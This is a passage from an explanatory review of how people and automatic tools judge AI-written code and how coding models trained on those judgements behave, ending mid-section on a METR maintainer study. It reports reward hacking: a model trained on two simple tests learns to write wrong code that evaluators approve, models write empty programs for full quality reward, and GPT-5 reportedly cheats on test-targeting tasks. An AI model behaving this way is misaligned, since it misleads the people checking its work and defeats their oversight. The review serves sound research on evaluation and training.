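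Instruction files cover only what someone thought to write down, and project members may disagree about those instructions too. A personal standard can also be bad. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026) tests whether coding assistants adapt to the standing preferences of invented users. One is a senior architect who cares more about clear architecture and established design patterns than about "minimal functional correctness". An assistant that follows these preferences faithfully may leave the architect's colleagues with well-structured code that doesn't work.

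The files also don't improve the comparisons that developers have already collected, because the annotators had no project file to consult. A reward model trained on their votes can't learn that payment services need checks that throwaway scripts don't. It could learn this only if both it and the annotators saw the project's standard alongside each pair.

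## How well people judge correctness and quality

The tidy but wrong program in the last section won because annotators spotted its bug in only 15 per cent of comparisons, an illustrative figure. To measure the real rate, researchers need pairs of programs where they already know which is the right choice, for instance because one passes a thorough set of tests and the other fails.

### Three developers per pair

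Liu and colleagues assembled 1,219 such pairs in 2024 for a benchmark called CodePrefBench. The 660 correctness pairs compared a human-written solution to a short Python exercise with a model's solution that had failed the tests. The 352 efficiency pairs compared a fast correct solution with a slower one, with speed measured by the number of processor instructions. The 207 security pairs compared code that an automatic analyser had flagged as vulnerable with a version that GPT-4o had repaired so that the analyser no longer flagged it.

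Eighteen developers judged the pairs. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted. Each judgement took 7.8 minutes on average, so a pair took 23.4 minutes of working time and cost about $6.10 at California's minimum wage. Experienced engineers would normally cost much more. The developers never reported low confidence on any of the three qualities.

They could also call a pair equal, which counted as half right. The last three columns below are calculated from the published scores and the share of ties.

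| Quality | Score | Picked the better program | Called it a tie | Picked the worse program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Security | 59.7% | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% |

The developers scored only 59.7 per cent on security, when calling every pair a tie would have scored 50 per cent. They usually saw no difference between the two programs, and they were confident about that too. When they did pick a winner, they were right about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for efficiency.

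Some of those ties may have been reasonable, because an analyser flags patterns that are often dangerous but can be harmless in a particular program. The correctness figure of 84.9 per cent was checked against more reliable answers, but it comes from short, self-contained exercises that the developers could test by hand. There is no reason to expect the same figure for a change that touches twelve files.

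The figure is also the score of a majority vote among three developers. If they had made their mistakes independently and never called a tie, individuals who were right about 75 per cent of the time would have produced a majority score of roughly 84.9 per cent. Their mistakes probably overlapped, since a subtle bug is hard for everyone to spot, so a single developer's accuracy is probably between 75 and 84.9 per cent. A company that collects only one judgement per pair gets this lower, individual accuracy.

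The best language model at the time scored 68.9 per cent on correctness, well below the developers, and another scored 99.5 per cent on security, far above them. Those models date from 2024 and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the comparison is out of date. The developers' scores are still informative because people have not improved in the same way.

### The pairs that disappeared

CodePrefBench's fourth set, for general preference, has no answer key. Liu and colleagues took 309 programming tasks, had a model write eight solutions to each, and chose the two that differed most in their text. Three developers then said which they would use, or skipped the pair if they had no preference. Only 145 pairs, or 47 per cent, remained after those with conflicting votes were removed.

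Dropping the rest makes sense for a benchmark, which needs a reference answer for each pair. But it removes the pairs on which developers' tastes differ, so a high score on the remaining 145 doesn't show how well an AI judge handles those differences. Some of the agreement on the 145 is probably luck, since three people choosing at random would all agree on about a quarter of the pairs.

After Liu and colleagues removed the pairs with open disagreements, the best model matched the developers' choice on 71.7 per cent of the rest. They examined the remaining data and concluded that sometimes both programs had strengths and weaknesses, so the developers' choice was one of several reasonable ones.

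### Comments that make code sound right

The same work introduced CodeFavor, a method for training a model to pick the better of two programs by a stated criterion. About a third of its training pairs came from changes to open-source projects. For the rest, a small Llama model wrote a solution, a larger one criticised and rewrote it, and the rewritten version counted as better. Liu and colleagues removed the comments from the model-written pairs, partly because a model's comments can make faulty code "sound right".

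Restoring the comments at test time lowered one CodeFavor model's accuracy in judging correctness from 63.0 to 59.1 per cent and another's from 59.5 to 53.3. Accuracy on efficiency and security hardly changed. Training the models on commented code as well did not fix the problem. The first model fell to 52.1 per cent on correctness, close to guessing, while the second recovered to 60.5 but lost more than 12 points on security.

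This finding is about two small models from 2024, and no people took part. Some evidence suggests that comments influence people too. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, asked 173 programmers to solve a JavaScript problem alone, then gave them an AI-written solution to draw on, with or without comments. They measured how closely each person's final code resembled the AI's. Programmers who saw comments adopted significantly more of the code, whatever their expertise.

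Adopting more of the code isn't necessarily a mistake, since the comments may have helped people understand a good solution. The experiment would have needed to include a wrong solution to show that comments make people less critical. An earlier study by Börstler and Paech, which the same paper cites, is more troubling because it found that comments made code seem more readable whether or not the comments were any good.

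Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) included wrong answers in their study, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. Developers increasingly have models write assertions so that people can check a short statement instead of a long program.

In one example, a function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The model's assertion looks for such a pair, but it only compares numbers that differ from each other. Given the list [2.0, 2.0], the function correctly returns true, but the assertion raises an error because it skips the only pair. The assertion also checks nothing when the function returns false.

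The study gave 86 Python programmers ten assertions each, half of them wrong. They recognised 74 per cent of the correct assertions and 49 per cent of the wrong ones, so about 41 per cent of the assertions they accepted were wrong. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both correct and wrong assertions. Explanations in plain English did not help overall. Programmers were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones, and poor explanations raised their confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 compared with no explanation.

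Ten other developers talked through their reasoning. They often checked an assertion clause by clause against the function's description. This works when a clause is missing, but not when a clause sounds right and does something slightly different from what the description says. The same weakness would affect anyone who reviews model-written tests for use as a training reward.

### Reading the code and running it

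An obvious remedy is to let people run the programs. BigCodeArena, a comparison site that Zhuo and colleagues described in October 2025, does this. It waits until both programs have run, so that a faster model gains no advantage, then shows the results side by side. Someone who asked for a gallery website can click through both versions and edit the code before voting.

Over five months the site collected 14,123 conversations. Zhuo and colleagues kept the 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two rounds and in which the visitor had run the code.

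These votes are fairly consistent. Two experts with more than five years' experience also judged 470 of the comparisons, running all the code and taking up to ten minutes on each. They agreed with the original votes 80.4 and 86.0 per cent of the time, and with each other 83.2 per cent of the time. Most disagreements arose because both programs worked and people had tried different things with them.

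People who watched the same screens can agree and still be wrong, and most of them didn't look for long. Of 5,557 recorded sessions in which visitors used a program's interface, 72 per cent lasted 30 seconds or less. In that time a visitor can find a button that doesn't work, but would probably miss that a booking form accepts a date in the past.

Zhuo and colleagues then had AI judges predict these votes in BigCodeReward, the test set behind CriterAlign's results, first from the code alone and then with the output, such as error messages and screenshots. Thirteen of the 15 models did better with the output. Four of them, all from 2025 or earlier, show the range:

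| AI judge | Agreement from code alone | Agreement with output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rose most on diagrams, from 55.0 to 71.8 per cent. It rose by about 6 points on problem-solving tasks, where the output is often just text. InternVL3-78B and the smaller InternVL3 model became much worse. Zhuo and colleagues attribute such drops to instability in how some models combine text and images.

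They take the results as support for showing people the output, but this support is weaker than it looks because the test measures agreement with the voters, not whether they were right. The voters had seen the output, so a judge that sees it too will naturally find their choices easier to predict. A judge that noticed a bug the voters had missed would score lower for it. No group of visitors voted from the code alone, so the data can't show how much running the code improved anyone's judgement.

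In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI gave contractors pairs of solutions to competition problems, one that passed its tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the passing one without running any code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and for some sets of problems they struggled to tell the two apart. However, the researchers had deliberately searched for difficult cases, and they had no comparison group that could run the code.

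Running a program probably helps people judge it, since some failures are obvious on screen and nearly invisible in the code. How much it helps depends on what they run. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) collected scientists' accounts of using AI-written code. Running the code was the most common check, in 52.8 per cent of accounts, followed by inspecting the output and reading the code. Only 3 per cent mentioned automated tests, and 2 per cent mentioned review by another person. More experienced programmers did not check very differently.

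Someone who runs both versions of the mean function on [2, 4] will get 3 from each and won't learn how either handles an empty list. Output is an even weaker guide to maintainability. A gallery website built from a dozen well-named components can look identical in a browser to one built as a single enormous function that developers would be afraid to change.

### Useful code that fails its tests

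People who vote for an incorrect program haven't always misjudged it. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023) asked 49 programmers at a large technology company to rate model-written Python functions. The programmers first judged whether each function did the same thing as a correct reference solution shown beside it. They then rated how useful the function would be as a starting point and how much work it would take to fix.

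Of the 213 functions that failed their tests, programmers rated 90, or 42 per cent, as at least somewhat useful. One example counts the even and odd digits in a number but fails on negative numbers, which can be fixed by taking the absolute value first. Of the 77 functions that passed, programmers rated only two below "somewhat useful".

Ratings of usefulness correlated at 0.94 with ratings of how easy the code was to fix, and at 0.87 with ratings of accuracy. The same people gave all three ratings within a few minutes, so these correlations are probably somewhat inflated. The 42 per cent isn't a typical rate, because Dibia and colleagues deliberately included many functions that failed their tests but closely resembled the reference solution. Such functions are often easy to repair.

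Only the judgements of accuracy can be checked against an objective result. Their correlation with whether the function passed its tests was 0.66, which is good but far from perfect for people who had a correct solution beside them. Annotators who compare two models' programs usually don't have a correct solution to consult.

Whether training should reward nearly correct code depends on what happens to the code next. A developer who gets a suggestion while typing can notice an error, such as a missing absolute value, and fix it, so the suggestion still saves some work. An agent that submits a finished change to a project has no developer correcting its code as it writes. If its model were trained on preference data from the first setting, it would learn to treat nearly correct code as almost as good as correct code.

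### Seven seconds to vote

*Copilot Arena* had developers compare code completions in the editor, where they make most of these choices. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a free extension that shows completions from two different models, one above the other in random order. Tab accepts the upper one, Shift+Tab accepts the lower one, and the extension records the choice as a vote. In three months it served more than 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, or about one vote for every 390 suggestions.

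The median vote came seven seconds after the completions appeared, which Chi and colleagues interpret as a sign that people considered both options. They may have, but Liu's developers needed almost seven minutes to judge correctness on short exercises. People voting in an editor already know what the code is for, which helps, but they don't have time to run it in seven seconds.

The votes produced a ranking of ten models that bore almost no relation to rankings from three test-based benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.1 or lower, but had a correlation of 0.62 with a ranking from people's votes on chatbots' coding answers. Chi and colleagues attribute the gap to the tasks, because the benchmarks mostly consist of interview-style puzzles, while the study's users were writing real software in 103 programming languages. Quick votes may also reflect correctness poorly. Both explanations are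 probably true, and the rankings can't separate their effects.

BigCodeArena's voters ran the programs, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.43 with BigCodeBench, one of the three benchmarks that Copilot Arena's ranking did not match. That fits the idea that running code brings people's votes closer to test results. But the comparison is rough because the two sites covered different models and requests, and a correlation across about ten models can shift a lot when two of them swap places.

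### Help from an AI critic

A model could point out bugs that annotators miss. OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques of code. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe each one, so that they would know which bugs reviewers should find. Other contractors, from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data, then reviewed the programs. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code.

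Even so, the contractors caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT did. The researchers attribute this mainly to how short the human reviews were, then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular library, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They add that some people could surely have beaten the models of the time. However, the contractors were a fair sample of the people who did the work, and inserted bugs are harder to find than most of a model's natural mistakes.

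A related check suggests that ordinary annotation misses some substantial problems. OpenAI ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that an annotator had rated flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with its critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second annotator reviewed flawless-rated answers without a critique, the figure was 6 per cent. Some of the gap exists because the first figure covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged. Most of the answers weren't code.

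CriticGPT also reports problems that don't exist. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called /safedir. The function checked only that the file's path began with "/safedir", so it would also open files in a folder called /safedir2. CriticGPT caught this security hole, but it also reported as a problem that the function opened files only for reading, although the request hadn't asked for anything more.

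In another critique, CriticGPT reviewed a short solution that a person had written to a request for functions to encrypt and decrypt a given string. It objected that the code didn't handle messages that weren't strings. An annotator who accepts that comment marks the program down for lacking a defensive type check that many engineers would consider pointless. McAleese and colleagues warn more generally that critic models may remove some human biases and introduce new, more consistent ones.

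Contractors with CriticGPT's help wrote fuller critiques than contractors alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that assisted people outperformed unassisted people 60 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no difference, and said OpenAI was starting to build such critics into its labelling. The 60 per cent figure comes from other contractors' ratings of the critiques and doesn't measure whether assisted annotators pick the right program more often. OpenAI did measure that on the competition problems, and the critic gave no significant help.

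CriticGPT saw only a question and an answer. Its successor, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, can search the whole project and run code. With those abilities it found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms. The team wants it to comment only when the expected benefit is positive:

benefit = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

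Suppose a reported bug has an 80 per cent chance of being real and fixing it would save an hour, while checking the report takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. The expected benefit is 0.8 × 60 − 5 − 0.2 × 10, or 41 minutes. With the same odds and checking time, a remark about a variable name that would save 2 minutes has a benefit of −5.4 minutes. This formula discourages comments on style, though naming problems can waste far more than 2 minutes if they stay in a project for years.

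Authors changed their code after 53 per cent of the reviewer's comments on human-written pull requests and 46 per cent of those on pull requests by OpenAI's Codex agent. A change shows that the author found the comment worth acting on, which is some evidence that the comment was right. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee. Annotators could make the same mistake, judging by Kaufman and colleagues' study, in which programmers grew more confident when they read poor explanations.

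The team keeps this reviewer separate from the automatic checks used in training. Those checks can be given extra information about the task, and their false alarms are acceptable because no developer has to read them. But a coding model trained too hard to satisfy the checks may become "overly cautious or stylised".

### What annotators notice and what they miss

The CodePrefBench results allow a better estimate than the 15 per cent in the last section's example. Suppose that the worse program in every pair looks tidier, and that developers who see no difference in substance pick the tidier one 73 per cent of the time, as in that example. The worse program then wins

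5.7 + 0.73 × 18.8 ≈ 19 per cent of the correctness comparisons

19.8 + 0.73 × 10.6 ≈ 28 per cent of the efficiency comparisons

3.4 + 0.73 × 73.9 ≈ 57 per cent of the security comparisons

On short exercises, three careful developers with several minutes each would still reward correctness even if wrong programs always looked better, but they would not reward security. Although the 73 per cent figure is an assumption, the ranking of correctness above security doesn't depend on it, because ties are much more common for security.

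Annotators are good at noticing failures that show up quickly, such as a wrong answer on an ordinary input, a page that doesn't load or a button that does nothing. They are much worse at noticing flaws that take an unusual input, specialist knowledge or a close reading of the code to find. The inserted bugs, flagged vulnerabilities and wrong assertions were all flaws of this second kind. Annotators' confidence is little help in distinguishing the two situations, since people reported about the same confidence in their good judgements of assertions as in their bad ones.

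How often people judge maintainability correctly is unknown. Visitors to BigCodeArena can vote on maintainability, and Dibia's programmers estimated how much work it would take to fix a function right away, but neither study checked these opinions against what happened when someone later changed the code. Checking them properly would require other developers to make the same change to both programs in each pair, while someone recorded how long it took and what broke.

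## What happens when models are trained on these judgements

A fixed set of pairs tests annotators on programs that already exist. Training is a harder test of their judgement, because the coding model keeps writing new programs and does more of whatever raises its score. Researchers have to change the reward and then examine the code to find out whether that includes bugs that judges overlook.

### Learning to pass a ten-minute check

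In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate correct solutions to programming puzzles from the APPS collection. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Each puzzle has about 34 tests, so the researchers could check whether a program was correct without relying on human judgement.

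Ten students, most of them in computer science or electronic engineering and all experienced in Python, judged programs the model wrote before and after the reinforcement learning. They didn't know which version of the model had written each program. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. They earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence.

After the model was trained, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the share that were correct barely rose. A team that measured progress by approval would have thought the model was much better. The students' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent, and their false positive rate, the share of wrong programs they approved, rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. The false positive comparison covers only the roughly 100 puzzles that both versions of the model got wrong,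 so a change in puzzle difficulty can't explain the rise.

The programming reward contained no preference data, although the paper's title suggests that the model learned this from human feedback. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated the way people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly relied on their own simple tests, about 2.4 per program. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its puzzle and 0 otherwise. They counted a test as simpler if more of the starting model's programs passed it.

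The reward imitated the evaluators reasonably well. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one evaluator and another and 0.49 between the verdicts and actual correctness. The other half of the study, which used questions about long texts, did involve learned preferences. Training against a reward model built from public votes on chatbots raised the false positive rate on those questions from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent. That makes a similar result for code more plausible, but the programming experiment itself used a reward based on too few tests.

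The trained model's wrong programs were also messier than the starting model's, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. In one pair, the starting model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set of tests, but the evaluators easily found the mistake because it was in a short, separate function. The trained model's program passed only 26.8 per cent, but its nested loops and conditions were hard to follow. The evaluators resorted to writing their own tests, and the program passed them all.

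The reward didn't measure readability, so nothing stopped the code from becoming harder to read as the model got better at passing simple tests. Annotators who compared programs by appearance might have pushed the model toward more readable code.

Some obvious warning signs disappeared too. One puzzle asks whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The starting model's program looked two places back in the queue without checking that anyone was there, and the evaluators spotted this easily. The trained model's program sensibly checked the position first, which removed this warning sign. The program was still wrong, but it passed all five tests that the evaluators wrote.

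Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for passing all the tests, and had evaluators judge the results on 160 of the 250 puzzles. This time correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the two-test reward. The evaluators' confidence also became a better guide to whether they were right. Most of the misleading effect therefore came from rewarding the model for passing two simple tests instead of the full set, rather than from reinforcement learning alone.

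The evidence is still thin. Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors after training, and the test of the average increase gave p = 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. A simpler test that only counts how many evaluators got worse gives about 0.02, so the direction is probably right, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the extra errors. There seems to be no published replication of the programming half. The model is also small and old, and current models would solve most of these puzzles, so the rates are a poor guide to tools in use today. The mechanism could still work with a stronger model on harder tasks, if the reward misses the same errors as the people checking the code.

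### Preferences without people

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, from July 2025, compares two ways of training on preferences. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the preferred program in each pair, while direct preference optimisation also uses the other program. The researchers tried each method, and one followed by the other, on six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

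Every label came from software tools or the researchers' own procedures, and no person compared any programs, despite the title. The table gives the results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

| Quality | What made a program "preferred" | Before training | Fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Both in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A higher score on tests, with harder tests counting for more | 20.8% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 25.8% |
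| Security | No vulnerability, where the other program had one inserted | 70.2% | 86.8% | 71.9% | 86.4% |
| Cleanness | No complaint from Pylint, an automatic checker | 82.1% | 94.8% | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Efficiency | Fewer processor instructions | 80.8% | 84.5% | 78.0% | 85.9% |
| Simplicity | Fewer possible paths through the code | 30.0% | 96.2% | 63.2% | 97.6% |
| Conciseness | Fewer tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes | 43.3% | 94.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% |

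The correctness figures are the share of puzzles the model solved within five attempts. The security figures come from a separate benchmark. The other figures are the share of programs, among those that passed their tests, that drew no complaints or beat a reference solution on the quality being measured.

The last two rows show how quickly a model can learn a consistent preference. Fine-tuning raised the share of the model's correct programs that were simpler than the reference from 30 to 96 per cent. But a token counter always ranks the same two programs the same way, so this doesn't show what a model would learn from annotators who split, say, 60 to 40.

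The study concludes that fine-tuning is enough when a best answer can be verified, as with correctness, and that combining it with preference optimisation works best for qualities such as efficiency. The second conclusion looks too strong. Fine-tuning alone solved more puzzles with simple code than the combination did for five of the six models. The combination was ahead on efficiency for four models, but by at most 0.4 percentage points, or two of the 500 test puzzles.

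A theoretical example in the same study is more useful for tracing a model's habits. Suppose a model writes three different programs for a request, with probabilities of 30, 20 and 50 per cent, and the only comparison prefers the first to the second. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the odds between those two, so its objective is fully met once the second program's probability reaches zero, even if the first's falls to 20 per cent and the third's rises to 80. The model would then write the preferred program less often than before training, and would usually write one that nobody had judged.

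The researchers saw something similar in small models. During preference optimisation, the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected programs fell, which they attribute to a shift towards whatever answer the model was already most likely to give. A habit that becomes more common during preference training may therefore not be one the judges liked.

### Rewarding quality alone

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes early experiments that rewarded a model whenever automatic analysis found no defects in its program. The model learned to write empty programs, or programs containing only comments. Such programs have no security holes or badly typed variables, so they received the full reward. The paper mentions this briefly and doesn't say how often it happened.

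Other automatic measures have the same weakness. Kadam's review describes one case in which effectively empty output scored 100 per cent on the Maintainability Index, a formula based on length and complexity, and another in which human reviewers rejected 55 per cent of the revisions that had satisfied a security analyser. Annotators would be unlikely to choose an empty program, so this failure is specific to automatic scores. A rubric that mostly lists faults to avoid could cause a milder version of it, because a program that attempts less has fewer places for faults.

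Yao and colleagues responded by averaging two scores:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

Quality is 1 if the analysis finds no defect and 0 if it finds any. A program that doesn't run gets −1. For maintainability, the analysis uses MyPy, a Python type checker. In the paper's example, one of the defects MyPy reports is a missing type annotation (a note of what kind of value a function returns). Neither version of the mean function has any annotations, so by that standard both score 0.

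The combined reward is a fixed weighted sum, so broken code can still score as high as working code. If α is 0.5, a correctly annotated version that fails every test gets 0.5, and so does version A, which passes them all but has no annotations. In the security experiments, training with the combined reward still beat imitation training in most comparisons, although Yao and colleagues measured quality with the same kind of analysis they had used as the reward.

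This overlap is common. Kadam points out that the same GPT-3.5 judge scored the CodeUltraFeedback training data and measured the gains from training on it. Side effects get even less attention. Of 124 studies of training methods in Kadam's review, 114 measured correctness, but only 15 measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. If training made a model's code more secure but harder to read, most of these studies would not have detected the loss of readability.

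Repeatedly asking a model to improve code can also make the code worse, even without any training. In one experiment that Kadam describes, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, revised ten secure programs, and critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6 per cent after five rounds. In another, adding an automatic check between rounds raised the rate of hidden deterioration from 12.5 to 20.8 per cent, because the checker's rules didn't detect when a revision removed defensive code.

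### Counting quality only when the tests pass

Masud and colleagues recommend a stricter rule that counts quality only if the program passes its tests. Under this rule, neither the empty program nor the useless but well-annotated one above gets credit for quality, because both fail their tests.

The condition has to be based on tests. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) uses a weaker condition on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It counts Pylint's score only if the program is valid Python, because Pylint is unreliable on code with syntax errors. But a file containing only a comment also meets this condition.

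Kadam's own experiments provide the most recent evidence on training in which quality counts only among working programs. They applied three training methods to two versions of Gemma 4, an open Google model. The first method trained the model to imitate programs that passed their tests and drew no complaints from analysis tools. The second used preference optimisation to favour the program with fewer complaints in each pair of passing programs. The third used reinforcement learning to reward programs that passed their tests and drew no complaints.

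The table gives results for the 31-billion-parameter version. In every column except the first, the model made four attempts and kept the best, judged first by the tests it could see and then by the analysis tools. Without that comparison, the benefit of extra attempts would look like a benefit of training.

| Measure | Untrained, one attempt | Untrained, best of four | Imitation | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning |
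|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability complaints per 1,000 lines | 26.5 | 19.2 | 16.7 | 15.1 | 12.9 |
| Complexity per function | 9.8 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| AI judge's score for readability and maintainability, out of 5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Correct on HumanEval+, a set of short exercises | 96.1% | 94.0% | 87.4% | 85.5% | 88.3% |
| Correct on recent contest problems | 27.7% | 29.1% | 27.3% | 28.0% | 28.1% |

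In Kadam's experiments, reinforcement learning removed a third of the issues that tools still flagged after picking the best of four attempts, but the code's complexity and the AI judge's score changed little. Readers could barely tell the difference either. When people rated samples of the code on a five-point scale, none of the three methods beat best of four by more than 0.07 points, with a margin of error of about 0.26.

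The results for correctness are mixed. All three methods lowered this model's score on HumanEval+ but raised the smaller version's score above its best-of-four result. On contest problems that appeared after the models' training data ended, neither version's score changed by more than the margin of error. Neither version degenerated into writing empty programs, but Kadam did not train a model on quality alone for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much the tests helped prevent this.

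The way training uses the reward creates another difficulty. Many coding models learn with a method called GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same task. In its usual form, it subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a working program earns 1 plus its quality score, and a failing one earns 0. On an easy task, all eight attempts pass, four with a quality score of 0.5 and four with 0.6. The average reward is 1.55 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the attempts with the lower quality score end up with −1 and the others with +1.

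On a harder task, four attempts pass with a quality score of 0.5 and the other four fail. The average and the spread are both 0.75, so the attempts again end up with −1 or +1. A style difference of a tenth of a point on the easy task therefore affects the model as much as the difference between working and broken code on the harder one. As a model passes more of its tests, more of the training depends on style, and a biased quality score does more harm. In versions of the method that don't divide by the spread, a small difference in style has only a small effect.

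The results also depend on how good the tests are. The programs that misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators would have passed the study's two simple tests. Kadam tried a method that revised programs and kept a revision only if it still passed the visible tests. With the larger Gemma model, this method scored 9.9 points lower on HumanEval+ than a single attempt, though again there was no such loss on the newer contests. Models can also write programs just to pass the tests. According to Kadam, GPT-5, a 2025 model, cheated in 76 per cent of tasks on a benchmark built to catch programs written only for particular tests. Such a program would count as working and would then earn a bonus if it was tidy.

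Tests are especially poor for settling disagreements about defensive checks. Paul and colleagues observe that tests usually supply only well-formed inputs, so they can miss code that breaks its agreement with the rest of the program. If no test passes an empty list to the mean function, versions A and B both count as working, and the choice between them depends on the quality score.

Much code can't be tested this way. Programs in real projects usually depend on other code, and languages such as Rust, Go and Swift compile whole modules together, which makes a single piece hard to run. Masud and colleagues point out that code completion models also often write fragments that won't run alone, and suggest comparing these with reference code instead. Developers give many of their quick accept-or-reject judgements on completions, so the condition is hardest to apply where that kind of feedback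 is plentiful.

Paul and colleagues built the Themis reward models partly for this reason. The models range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and can score code without running it. Their accuracy on pairs of existing programs is encouraging, but Paul and colleagues did not use them to train a coding model. The researchers did test whether the models can score reliably when given misleading inputs and rank longer lists of programs, which they consider necessary for training.

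A coding model trained using Themis as its reward model might learn to write code that is easier to change, or it might learn surface features that accepted GitHub changes happen to share. When code can be run, developers could test it for correctness and use a model like Themis to choose among the programs that pass. If the code can't be run, the reward model would also have to judge correctness, and the coding model could exploit its mistakes.

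### Tracing a habit to feedback

A coding model might wrap nearly every operation in an exception handler because annotators preferred programs with handlers. It could also have learned this from its original training code or from worked examples. A test-based reward could encourage it too, if handlers stop programs from crashing on simple tests. To separate these causes, researchers need to count the handlers the same model writes just before and just after training on human preferences.

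None of the experiments above tested how training on human judgements changes the style of a model's code. Wen and colleagues compared one model before and after training, but their programming reward came from tests. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* and Kadam's experiments used preference optimisation with labels from tools. The Qwen team did train on real reactions from senior engineers, but they measured how many more tasks the model solved, which doesn't cover style.

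Kadam cites a chatbot study in which a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. If that applied to code, annotators who like thorough answers could produce a model that adds comments and checks everywhere, but Kadam found no study that measured this. GRPO also has a bias that can make answers longer, especially wrong ones. Long-winded code could therefore come from a reward based only on tests, with no human taste involved.

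Some of the material for a proper comparison is already public. Tülu 3, an open recipe from late 2024, includes versions of the model from before and after its preference stage. Anyone could give both versions the same few hundred requests and count the exception handlers, type checks and comments in their code. But an AI judge supplied most of the preferences, so the result would reflect its taste more than that of working programmers.

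A before-and-after count would also need a control, because preference optimisation can make a program more common even if nobody judged it. Suppose the share of functions with a handler rises from 10 to 30 per cent. Researchers could repeat the training from the same starting point, but swap the winner and loser in every pair where one program has more handlers than the other. If the share then stays near 10 per cent or falls, the judges' preference for handlers probably caused the original rise, but if it still reaches 30 per cent, that preference was not the cause.

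Researchers could first run a simpler test that requires no training. NVIDIA has published its code comparisons, so they could count how often the preferred answer contains more exception handlers than the rejected one. They would have to compare answers of similar length and correctness, since longer answers have more room for handlers. If the number of handlers made no difference to which answer NVIDIA's annotators preferred, the annotators would be an unlikely source of the habit.

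## What maintainers and repositories show about the resulting code

Maintainers' judgments are a better test of code than annotators' because maintainers decide which changes enter a project, and they or their colleagues have to work with the code afterwards. The most careful study of maintainers' judgments of AI-written code is *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do.

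METR recruited four active maintainers from three Python projects: two from scikit-learn (machine learning), one from Sphinx (documentation) and one from pytest (testing). They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, mixed with 47 human-written changes that the projects had once merged. The AI-written changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025). For each change, the maintainers said whether they would accept it and, if not, gave the main reason.

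METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change, which matters because maintainers sometimes reject code for its apparent origin. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that maintainers usually gave no reason for closing or flagging pull requests they identified as AI slop. When they did, the reasons ranged from build failures to "looks AI to me". METR concedes that its maintainers could sometimes have guessed the source from the style of the code, or recognised an old change written by a human.

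### The gap between tests and maintainers

The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human changes, or 32 of 47. METR treats this as the baseline for these reviewers and divides every acceptance rate by it:

adjusted rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

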